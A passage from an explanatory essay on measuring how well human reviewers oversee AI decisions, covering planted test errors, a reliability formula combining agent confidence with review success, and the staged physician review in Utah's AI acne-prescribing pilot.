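The test may also change how people work. Reviewers who know about planted errors may read more carefully, and planting errors makes errors more common, which probably makes people better at noticing them. If an agency runs the test for a month and then stops, the result will overstate how well its ordinary review works. Airports avoid this problem by running the test continuously, so the extra care is part of the normal process and the measured rate reflects it.

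When testing is permanent, screeners can come to recognise images they have seen before, and caseworkers would soon learn to spot a client whose telephone number never works. Secret testing could also make staff feel spied on. The agency can tell them that it plants errors, but not when, and promise not to punish anyone for a single miss.

The most serious objection to planting errors is that one might affect a real person. A family could lose its home because of a false refusal, and a false entry in a medical record could mislead the next doctor. Using closed cases under new names removes most of this risk, because no claimant is waiting for the result. The software that stops decisions on planted cases from taking effect should use a list of case numbers that the caseworkers can't see, and someone should check every day that it has accounted for each planted case. If an organisation can't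 guarantee that planted errors will be stopped, for example because an AI agent acts directly on a live system, it should test reviewers on a copy of the system.

### A target for people and AI together

Once an organisation has measured its reviewers, it can work out whether the whole arrangement is good enough. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a way to do this for agents. The organisation chooses a target for the share of cases that must end correctly, and a rule for which cases go to people, such as all those where the agent's stated confidence is below some threshold. The reliability of the whole system is then

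(share accepted unreviewed × accuracy on those) + (share reviewed × review success),

where review success is the share of reviewed cases that end with the right answer.

Suppose an agent is confident in 70% of cases and right in 80% of those. The other 30% go to human review, and the agent is right in only half of them. Alone, the agent is right in 71% of all cases. To reach a target of 76%, at least two thirds of the reviewed answers must be right after review. Reviewers who catch 50% of errors and wrongly override 5% of correct answers would bring the reviewed cases to 72.5% and the whole system to nearly 78%. Reviewers with the same two rates would lower accuracy if only 5% of the answers they saw were wrong, instead of half.

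An organisation that assumed its reviewers would be right 95% of the time would expect 84.5%. Chatrath and colleagues allow this assumption, but any pass is then conditional on the assumption being true. They also calculate the lowest rate of review success at which the system would still pass, so the organisation can test its reviewers against that figure. This test would provide much of the evidence Green wants agencies to produce before they rely on human oversight.

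As with the threshold in the fact-checking experiment, the organisation has to test its rule on cases it didn't use to choose the rule. The result must be far enough above the target that chance is an unlikely explanation. If the system fails, the organisation can't adjust the threshold and try again on the same cases, because it would be fitting the rule to those cases. It also has to measure review success under the rule it means to use, since a rule that sends people fewer cases may send them harder ones.

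Chatrath and colleagues, mostly at Scale AI, tried the method on 16 agent systems and 750 questions about patients' records. Without human review, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. But to reach 76%, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, presumably because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. An organisation that compared the two on accuracy alone would miss this difference in staff time.

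### When is it safe to review less?

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, physicians review the AI's decisions after it has made them. From then on, they check a weekly sample.

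Suppose the physicians find no errors among the first 100 patients. If the AI were wrong for 3% of patients, the chance of 100 correct prescriptions in a row would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. An error rate near 3% is therefore still just about plausible. After 500 patients without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6%. (As a rule of thumb, it is 3 divided by the number of cases.)

These limits assume that physicians catch every error. If they catch only some, each limit has to be divided by the catch rate.

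| No errors found among | Physicians catch every error | They catch half | They catch 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| 500 patients | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2% |

Rare errors may not appear at all. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 40% chance of occurring among the first 500 patients.

The consumer group Public Citizen objected to this kind of design before the acne pilot began, warning in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes episodic instead of continuous when physicians review only an initial set of cases. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, is less critical of an earlier pilot, in which an AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. She counts its staged review, of 250 patients beforehand and 1,000 afterwards, among its meaningful safeguards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous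 AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

Physicians who approve thousands of correct prescriptions may stop reading them, so continuous review isn't necessarily better. Whether 100 patients are enough depends on how much harm an error would do and what share of errors the physicians catch. An error rate of 3% may be tolerable for acne creams but not for blood thinners. The number of patients treated doesn't show how well the physicians spot errors, so that has to be tested separately.

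The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets outside auditors vetted by the office receive anonymised patient data to validate the results statistically. Such an auditor could have physicians prescribe for a random sample of patients before they see the AI's choice. The auditor could also add invented patients whose prescriptions the physicians ought to reject, such as someone whose rash looks like acne but isn't, to the physicians' queue. If the company later changed the AI substantially, the count of patients would have to start again, because the earlier results would describe the old version.
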